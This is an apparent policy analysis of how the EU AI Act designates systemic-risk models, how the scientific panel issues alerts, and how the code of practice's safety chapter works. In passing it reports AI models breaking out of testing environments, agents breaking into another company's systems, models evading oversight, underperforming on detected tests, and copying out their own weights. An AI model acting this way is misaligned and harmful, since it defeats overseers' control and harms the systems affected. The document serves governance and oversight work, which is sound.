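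The example becomes harder if someone else adds the cyber skill. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP in this example. A group could add a dangerous skill with far less computation. But the threshold is only indicative, and the underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat the group as a provider. An advocate could ask the Commission to make this explicit in the next revision of the guidelines.

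### The record so far

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any designation under the AI Act or published the official list. On 25 October 2026, its online text of Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list.

The AI Office must nevertheless have a working idea of which models belong in the category. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026 and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also describe an official channel for providers' notifications and reassessment requests. The Office may be withholding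 names for confidentiality, or it may not have finished the list.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Under that act, which regulates online services, the Commission designates the largest services by their number of users in the EU. The decision places no duties under the AI Act on the models behind ChatGPT. It is also weak evidence of how readily the Commission would use Article 52, because counting users is much easier than establishing that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

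Asking for the list is an easy first step for advocates because the Commission must publish it, although the Act sets no date. They could request access to documents or persuade a member of Parliament to put a written question. Such a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member, led the Commission to disclose how many of the AI Office's staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. With a public list, evaluators could see which capable models are missing.

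### Objections to working model by model

A provider can ask the EU courts to annul a designation, and the first case would be risky because the central terms are untested. A ruling that "equivalent" means equivalent in every field would make it much harder to designate specialised models. The courts usually leave the Commission some discretion over complex technical judgements, but they check its facts, its reasoning and whether it heard the provider. Filing a case does not automatically suspend the decision, so the duties would normally apply in the meantime. The legal risk is a reason to start with a model that is strong in several fields and whose results more than one team has reproduced, rather than with the narrow cyber model in the example.

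Critics can also argue that capability tests are too weak to support a legal decision, because scores depend on the evaluator's tools and effort, and a developer may have trained on the test questions. These problems are serious when the difference between two models is small, but less so when a model completes difficult attacks on new test systems and most models of its size cannot. The AI Office also has some capacity to check such evidence. Agence Europe reports that the Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

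Closed models are harder to assess from outside, because an evaluator sees only what the provider's public service allows. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents. The workshop concerns models already in the systemic-risk category, so it will not give evaluators access to unclassified ones. But its questions include what qualifications evaluators need and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade them. An organisation that helps answer those questions may have its evidence taken more seriously in a designation case.

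The lack of any deadline is harder to overcome. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission, but the Commission "may" designate a model and can take as long as it likes to decide. An evaluator could send excellent evidence and never receive an answer, and the model may become obsolete in the meantime. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched complaint and whistleblower tools, which give some outsiders a place to send information, but a complaint does not oblige the Commission to designate a model.

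For this reason, doing an evaluation solely to obtain a designation is risky. It is more worthwhile if the results would be worth publishing anyway or could also support a submission on the compute threshold or the counting rules. The evaluator can then send the same evidence to the scientific panel. A qualified alert from the panel would give the Commission a formal warning from its own advisers, but the Commission would still have no deadline for deciding.

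## Alerts from the scientific panel

If the scientific panel puts an evaluator's evidence into a qualified alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to investigate. Under the Act, the panel's 60 members are the only outside experts whose warning starts such a deadline. This is the main reason to regard the panel as the most direct way for experts to influence enforcement. Several members also come from AI safety research, and they can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission.

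The route is narrower than it looks, however. An alert needs 31 votes, and the AI Office can close it without investigating.

### The grounds for an alert

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk category.

Both grounds require only suspicion. An alert about risk might rest on tests in which a model already on sale in the EU helped novices plan an attack with a pathogen. An alert about classification might concern a provider that seems to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without notifying anyone, or an efficient model below that threshold that performs as well as the leading models.

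The alert must identify a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. It can also contain anything else the panel considers relevant, including "information gathered on its own initiative". This wording lets members rely on an outside group's published evaluation instead of waiting for a company's confidential documents.

The list of what an alert must contain has a small drafting flaw. It refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", so a company could argue that the panel may only warn about models already classified as having systemic risk. The argument is weak, because the panel's power to warn that a model meets the conditions for that classification would then have almost no use.

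After an alert, the Commission "may" use its investigative powers to assess the matter, but it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Those powers include requesting information, evaluating the model and requesting measures from the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

### How many members each step takes

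The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the voting rules and caps the panel at 60 members. The Commission filled every seat.

| Step | Rule | Members needed, out of 60 | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare an alert | Members may do so at any time on their own initiative | No minimum | Nobody |
| Seek a hearing with stakeholders | At least three members ask the Chair | 3 | The Chair, who may then ask the Secretariat to organise it |
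| Seek a request for information to a provider | A rapporteur (the member leading a task) applies, with the authorisation of at least one third of members | 20 | The AI Office, which must find the request necessary and proportionate |
| Issue a qualified alert | At least a simple majority of members | 31 | Nobody |

An alert needs the support of a majority of all panel members, including those who don't vote. The 31 votes required amount to 69 per cent of those voting if 45 members take part, and 82 per cent if 38 do. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no.

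The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this problem. They must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used that method for alerts, inactive members would no longer block them. But the panel can adopt its rules only in agreement with its Secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre jointly run.

Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) objected that the draft regulation required a qualified majority for an alert, even though an alert does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk category. The final version requires only a simple majority. For comparison, a two-thirds majority would take 40 votes.

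A request for information needs fewer votes than an alert but has more conditions. The Secretariat must have appointed the rapporteur, so members who start an alert by themselves cannot seek a company's documents until it appoints one of them. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request and must give reasons if it refuses.

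Even when the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can see the documents, and only for a limited time. The European Commission's regulation provides for two contributors, so 31 members might have to vote on an alert when only three of them have read the confidential evidence. The other 28 would have to trust their colleagues or rely on public evidence, which makes good public evidence more valuable.

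Members are also short of time. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts members prepare on their own initiative. An outside team that has already run and checked the tests and published the logs would save members weeks of unpaid work.

### What the AI Office must do with an alert

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use any of its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

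The word "complete" makes the deadline less strict. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 February, which gives the AI Office until 15 February. On 12 February the AI Office asks for more data, and the panel's members take until 12 March to supply it. The alert is complete only then, so the deadline moves to 26 March. The regulation sets no limit on how many times the AI Office can ask, and no penalty for missing the deadline.

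The deadline also covers only the decision to open an inquiry, not designation. After an alert about an unclassified model, the AI Office could send the provider a few questions within two weeks and then take a year to decide whether to designate the model.

If the AI Office acts on an alert, the Secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures, which gives panel members a role in the inquiry that follows.

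### Who the members are

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge, where he belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

The European Commission's official list of panel members includes many names that AI safety researchers would recognise. Yoshua Bengio is a Turing Award winner who has warned for years about loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave co-founded the research non-profit FAR.AI. Markus Anderljung has written on how governments could regulate frontier models. Mantas Mazeika works at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). The panel also includes experts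 from other fields, such as the lawyer Michèle Finck, the economist Jakub Growiec and the roboticist Raja Chatila. Most members work in universities.

Bengio also co-chairs a separate body with a similar name, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly established. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presented a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing. The UN panel can publish its findings worldwide but cannot issue an alert under the AI Act.

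At least four-fifths of the EU panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country in that group can have more than three. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, feared that this would fill the panel with generalists. *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) called for specialists in frontier AI, independent evaluators and younger researchers, and reported that hundreds of people had applied. Judging by the membership list, he got much of what he wanted. Forty-nine members count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum, and the other 11 include Bengio and Gleave.

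Safety advocates still cannot count on the panel as an ally. If 20 members shared their priorities, which is a guess, those 20 could authorise a request for information on their own but would need another 11 votes for an alert. Those votes would have to come from people who study law, economics or robotics, and who may worry more about manipulation or discrimination than about loss of control.

### Independence and confidentiality

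During their term, panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must act impartially and "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 68. "Anyone" includes advocacy groups, governments and the Commission.

Past ties are allowed if members declare them. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked applicants to list their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding from the past five years, as well as their current investments and the interests of close family. It also asked whether they had "represented interests or defended an opinion" in the field. The form covers non-profits as well as companies, so a researcher who once testified for a safety group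 has to declare the testimony.

The Commission decides whether a declared interest is a conflict. If it is, the Commission can refuse the appointment or exclude the member from certain meetings, drafting work, or the vote on an item. Because an alert needs a majority of all members, a member who cannot vote probably still counts in the total. In that case, if the Commission barred six of the 60 members from a vote on one company's model, the alert would need 31 votes from the remaining 54.

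Members must also keep confidential whatever they learn through the panel. They can read what an advocate sends them, but they cannot tell the advocate what the AI Office knows about the model. An advocate should expect an acknowledgement at most, which doesn't mean that nothing is happening.

### The panel's first six months

The panel held a special meeting with Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission, members discussed loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable ones) and how well people can still monitor models. The Commission was already looking into the incidents, and by that day it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the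 question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. Panel members had discussed that subject on 9 October, so the question may have come from them, but the Commission has not said which questions the panel contributed.

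The panel has had its clearest effect on enforcement so far by giving the AI Office technical advice it wanted. This did not require an announced alert or, as far as outsiders can tell, a formal vote.

The second regular meeting followed on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and on where it needs scientific help. Members then worked out the scope of their initial work in five areas:

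- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

The AI Office also invited members to propose further topics, so the agenda is still open. New evidence could affect it more now than in a year.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The Commission's report on the November meeting mentions the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no alert. The report would have been an obvious place to mention one, so the omission is fairly good evidence that there was none. It is not proof, because the implementing regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's opinions, recommendations and rules of procedure, but not its alerts. An alert that the AI Office had closed could therefore remain unknown to the public.

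### Getting evidence to the panel

Outside groups can make it easier for panel members to write an alert or ordinary advice, but they cannot issue an alert, vote on one or require the panel to consider one. The regulation provides a secure interface for the panel to send alerts to the AI Office, but none for outsiders to send evidence to the panel.

The simplest way to prompt an alert is to publish strong evidence and send it to the panel members who work on the subject, with a copy to the Secretariat. A useful submission would include the information Article 90 requires in an alert, with the code and data attached. It should also include any results that weaken the case, since members will have to defend the alert to colleagues who are looking for such results.

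A hearing is the most formal way for advocates to give the panel evidence. If three members ask, the Chair may have the Secretariat organise one to inform an alert or another task. The Secretariat must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for agendas and minutes, but the final regulation does not require them. The panel does not appear to have held a hearing yet. An advocate could reasonably suggest one on, for example, how to test open-weight models for cyber skills, and offer witnesses who disagree with each other. Companies could also take part.

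The Advisory Forum, a separate body for companies, civil society and academics, might be a better place for organisations to argue for a position. Uuk reports that Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe is one of its new co-chairs, and that the panel's chair and vice-chair met the Forum on 16 November to discuss how the bodies could work together. Technical groups can also work directly for the AI Office. The Irish Times (2026) found that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the evaluation group METR, to help it recognise signs that models are evading human oversight.

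Joining the panel takes longer. The term is two years, so the present one should end around June 2028. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the last call opened on 16 June 2025, almost a year before the appointments. On the same timetable, the next would open around June 2027. A reserve list covers seats that fall vacant, but it consists of people who qualified under the 2025 call, so newcomers can join it only if the Commission issues another call.

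Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including compute measurement and risks such as misalignment and deception. They also had to have no contracts with providers. This is awkward for evaluators, many of whom get access to models and earn income by testing them under contract. An organisation that wants a seat in 2028 may need to keep at least one suitable researcher off such work.

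Nationality will matter too. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden already have the maximum of three members each. If all three members from one of these countries seek renewal, a new applicant from that country would have to displace one of them. Sixteen countries, including Denmark, Ireland and Portugal, have only one member, so a strong candidate from one of them has a better chance. Supporting a few researchers in these countries in 2027 could be a cheap investment for a funder.

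### The danger of lobbying members

Sending members evidence is different from pressing them to vote a certain way. A campaign that published a list of the 60 members, counted their likely votes and urged supporters to write to the undecided ones could ruin the alert, though it would be normal in Parliament.

The reason is legal as well as political. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to the Commission, warned that AI providers could successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not "objectively impartial". It cited a March 2024 case in which the drug company D&A Pharma had succeeded on such grounds. The letter was about industry, but a provider could make the same argument about safety groups. The provider would not have to prove actual bias, because objective impartiality also depends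 on whether there are legitimate grounds for doubt.

A provider that wanted to challenge the panel's impartiality in court could already cite some evidence. Members' declarations of interests are public, some members work for organisations that warn about catastrophic risk, and, according to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 members, including the chair, belong or have belonged to a single research centre. None of this is improper, but a judge may view it differently if the file also contains emails in which a campaign group told those members how to vote.

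Advocates can avoid most of the danger by sending panel members only what they would be happy to see published, and by letting the members decide what to do. It also helps if the research comes from more than one group, at least one of which has no position on the Act.

### How much an alert can force

The main objection to working through the panel is that an alert obliges the Commission to do very little. The AI Office has to read the alert and make a decision, but it does not have to question the provider, test the model or designate it. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for information. The Commission can also act without an alert, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic without announcing one.

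This objection is correct about the law, but it underrates the effect of an alert on an institution that would prefer not to decide. The AI Office can otherwise leave an awkward case alone indefinitely without anyone formally deciding to drop it. Once there is an alert, an official has to close the file knowing that at least 31 experts whom the Commission itself selected saw reason to suspect a serious problem. If the model later caused harm, Parliament and the press would want to know who closed the file. Article 92 also names an alert as a particular reason for the Commission to evaluate a systemic-risk model itself, which would help the Commission if the provider called the evaluation arbitrary.

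An alert is therefore likely to matter most for models that the AI Office would otherwise overlook or find politically inconvenient, such as an efficient open-weight model just below the threshold or one from a European company that governments want to protect. It would add much less to a case that the press is already covering widely.

Secrecy weakens this reply, because a record puts pressure on the Commission only if someone outside can find out that it exists. Panel members are bound to confidentiality, and the AI Office must inform the AI Board before it takes measures, but not when it closes an alert. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to publish alerts with the names of models and providers removed, along with a summary of each decision by the AI Office. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported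 that the final rules differed significantly from the draft on transparency, but the final rules contain neither requirement.

Advocates could raise this again with little effort, since the Commission can amend the implementing regulation without reopening the Act. As a smaller step, the AI Office could publish each year how many alerts it received and how many it closed without action. These figures would reveal no trade secrets, and Parliament could ask for them now.

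## The code of practice and the Commission's guidelines

The compute threshold, designation and the panel's alerts affect which models the AI Office examines, while the code of practice and the guidelines affect what it expects of those models' providers. Article 55 is worded so generally that most of what a company does to comply depends on the interpretation of terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art".

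Working on interpretation first makes sense because a stricter reading applies to every systemic-risk model at once, needs no vote in Parliament or the Council, and can start from an outsider's draft. For instance, the interpretation of one clause on outside testing can determine whether independent experts see a model before the public does.

### The code's legal standing

The code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board then found the code adequate, so providers can use it to show compliance. The Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that show compliance in other ways. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*,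 expect this to mean potentially fewer audits and easier information requests. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Following the code does not guarantee compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it as giving a presumption of conformity. This reading is common, but recital 41 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus contradicts it. The code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the code "cannot discharge a duty". In principle, the AI Office could find that a signatory followed every measure and still breached Article 55, but it would struggle to justify a large fine because it endorsed the measures itself.

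The Omnibus also changed who assesses the code, which the AI Office and the Board previously did together. Under the amended Article 56(6), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission assesses the code, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish its assessment.

The Commission's power to impose common rules on all providers depends on that assessment. Under *Article 56*, it can use the power if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the code is found inadequate. The first ground lapsed when the code appeared, so the Commission would now have to reject a code it has endorsed. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission noted in its opinion that the code has no formal performance indicators, accepted its reporting commitments as adequate for now, and did not rule out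 a later reassessment. An advocate who wants binding common rules would need evidence that the code is failing in practice. Even then, a committee of member states would vote on the replacement, which might be weaker.

The code is a reference point even for providers that have not signed it. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these providers justify their own methods by comparing them with the code's measures. The guidelines also say that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

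### The guidelines' legal standing

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) describes the guidelines as a 36-page document covering how to classify models, who counts as a provider, the open-source exemptions, and enforcement. The guidelines mostly settle which companies and models the duties cover, while the code deals with what those companies then do.

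The European Commission states that its guidelines are not legally binding, but under EU case law it normally has to follow guidelines it has published or give reasons for departing from them. A company can therefore rely on a lenient passage, such as the exception for distillation in the compute-counting rules, until the Commission rewrites it.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI guidelines* (2025) notes that the Commission circulated a draft for consultation in April 2025, three months before the final text. Advocates can respond to consultations like this one, but they can also go through the AI Board. Article 66, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Board issue opinions on codes and guidelines on its own initiative. Each member state has one representative on the Board, and its government may also make that person the contact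 point for stakeholders. Advocates who cannot get a meeting in Brussels may be able to meet the representative in their own country.

### From the framework to the release decision

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments in 40 pages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

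A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. The framework must include:

- the points in a model's development and use at which the company will run extra, lighter tests;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards each level of risk would require;
- a forecast of when the company's models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far;
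- any process by which governments or other outsiders influence release decisions;
- the people responsible for managing risk;
- the procedure for updating the framework.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it.

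Four risks are compulsory subjects for every model:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that range from major accidents to concentration of power.

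For each of the four named risks, the company defines risk tiers. These must be measurable, rest at least partly on the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. In an invented example for cyberattacks, the first tier might cover models that help amateurs exploit known flaws, the second models that can break into a small company's network unaided, and the third models that can do the same to a well-defended bank. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or someone gets round the safeguards.

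The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take whatever steps are necessary, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

This is much more than Article 55 explicitly requires, but the company still sets its own thresholds. The chapter contains no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no common test score at which a tier begins, so two companies with equally dangerous models could put them in different tiers and both follow the procedure. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, observes that the final version has less detail on these frameworks and relies more on general principles, which leaves companies unsure what to include.

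### Testing, before and after release

A company must complete the full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before placing a model on the market. These evaluations can be question sets, red-teaming, or studies of how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task, but they must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

Weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe, so the chapter has detailed rules on how thorough testing must be. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least matching what a realistic attacker could do with it, and must guard against the model underperforming because it detects the test. They need enough computing power and staff and, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

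Independent external evaluators must also test the model. They cannot depend on the company financially, and they need relevant expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question.
2. The company has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early.

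A different provision applies after release and may be more useful to advocacy groups with technical staff. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, its written reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The first exception applies here too, but when it doesn't, a research group can apply under these terms now. A refusal without good reasons would be worth reporting to the AI Office.

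### Model reports and incident deadlines

Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the company must justify its decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include any available reports from external evaluators and the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

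If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version on time. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete test results. The company must update the report whenever it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

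The deadlines for serious incidents are among the most precise rules in the chapter.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
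| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. Its first report is due by 6 March. If it files on that day and the incident remains unresolved, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

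A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger these deadlines. Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline. The company must consider them in its risk management and include related patterns in its incident reports, but the AI Office may not learn of them promptly. A reporting rule for near misses would be a natural proposal for the next revision.

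### The words that leave most to judgement

"Appropriate" appears throughout the chapter. Its glossary definition is a measure "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The definitions of those two standards differ in a way that matters to advocates:

- Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best method. If the companies ignore a good method, it is not best practice.
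- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and goes beyond best practice. Outside researchers can advance it without the companies' agreement.

The chapter requires model evaluations and risk estimation to be at least state of the art. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to meet that standard too, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A material improvement in evaluation methods is also a listed reason why a company may have to update a model report. An outside team can therefore change what signatories have to do without any amendment to the code by publishing a better test, for example of a model's ability to evade oversight.

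*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) is an early attempt at this kind of work. It selects 19 public benchmarks, links each to specific harms and groups the harms under the four named risks. It then runs models under fixed conditions using Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Public benchmarks alone probably fall short of the state of the art, because a developer may have trained on the questions and because the chapter also requires open-ended testing. But results produced the same way for every model would help the AI Office notice when a company's own figures look implausibly low.

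The exception for similarly safe models also needs interpretation. A company may disregard minor gains in capability over the reference model if they do not materially increase the risk. The chapter does not say whether a model that used this exception can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a company could release five models, each slightly more capable than the one before, and have outsiders test only the first. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that external evaluators tested.

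### One exception, two readings

The other exception applies when a company has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts". The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example, but does not define "early".

Suppose a company opens a public call eight weeks before it plans to release a model. Two qualified groups apply before the call closes four weeks later, and contracts and security checks take another two weeks. That leaves two weeks for testing, although the chapter treats at least four weeks as appropriate for most evaluations.

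On a lenient reading, the company has done what the example describes. It reports that no evaluator could do the work in time and releases the model on schedule. It must account for the extra uncertainty, so it adds a paragraph to the model report. In the company's own tests, the model scored 54 per cent on a set of dangerous tasks. The company's next risk tier starts at 60 per cent, so it adds no safeguards.

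On a strict reading, a search is early only if it leaves time for the testing. The call, the contracts and the tests take ten weeks, so the company started at least two weeks too late and has to postpone the release. If it had searched in time and found nobody, it could use the exception, but it would have to assume that outside testers might have elicited more capability from the model. Adding 10 points for this would bring the score to 64 per cent and put the model in the next tier, whose safeguards the company would need before release.

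The strict reading is better supported. Signatories accept that the chapter should be read in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and under the lenient reading a company could qualify for the exception through its own delay. A company that uses the exception must justify it in its model report, so the AI Office can object, but the public may never learn that the exception was used.

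The Commission could remove most of the ambiguity with one sentence of guidance stating how long before release the search for evaluators must begin. Evaluators can also make the exception harder to use by answering calls quickly and having their security arrangements ready. Funding that preparation may help outside testing as much as funding lobbying would.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Signing the safety chapter has little practical effect for a company without a systemic-risk model.

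xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. For safety advocates, this is the part that matters most.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, and neither Meta nor the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were on the list of signatories in September 2026. All three have released powerful models with open weights, so the code has less influence on open-weight developers, whose releases are the hardest to reverse. Any of their models that meet the conditions for systemic risk remain subject to Article 55, but the AI Office has to assess the developers' compliance methods without the code's common format.

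### How the text and its interpretation can change

The safety chapter has no update clause. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to create an update mechanism, with regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and immediate emergency updates in very rare cases. The Commission partly met this request in its opinion of 1 August 2025. According to CADE, the Commission expects the AI Office to coordinate updates at least every two years, and new technology, emerging risks or enforcement experience could prompt changes.

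Two years from that opinion is 1 August 2027. The first drafting took nine months, so an equally long revision would have had to start in November 2026 to finish by then. The chairs thought later reviews could be less thorough, but advocates who want changes should still have draft wording ready in the first months of 2027. The code is voluntary, and the chapter does not state that existing signatories must accept a revised version, so a much stricter text could lose some of them.

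Article 56(8), quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, also links revision of the code to emerging standards. Technical work on a standard may therefore affect the code before the standard replaces it.

Issuing guidance is quicker than revising the code and requires no new signatures. Signatories have already agreed that the chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with" AI Office guidance on the Act. A company that signed in 2025 therefore accepted that later guidance could affect what its commitments mean, although guidance that contradicted the text could be challenged.

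Some of this interpretation happens in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs to encourage consistent use of the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the group discussed "marginal-risk" clauses on 17 July 2026. Such a clause in a company's framework lets it go further with its own models if a competitor releases something potentially unsafe. The AI Office told signatories that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

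The chapter does not mention marginal-risk clauses and, read strictly, it might not allow them, since it requires a company to find its own model's risks acceptable. The AI Office's position may be a sensible compromise, but it was taken in a forum that belongs to the companies. Advocates could ask the AI Office to put such positions in writing and invite comments on them. They could also propose a definition of "exceptional", for example by requiring a company to notify the AI Office before it relies on the clause.

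### The report on Commitment 8

The Commission also publishes studies on how to interpret individual parts of the code. One of them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It also addresses what providers should do first.

Commitment 8 has three measures. A company must define who is responsible for managing risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report concentrates on the first, Measure 8.1, because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. The measure divides responsibility into four parts:

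- oversight, for example by a risk committee of the board;
- ownership, by executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research;
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products;
- assurance, for example by an internal auditor who reports to the board on whether the arrangements work.

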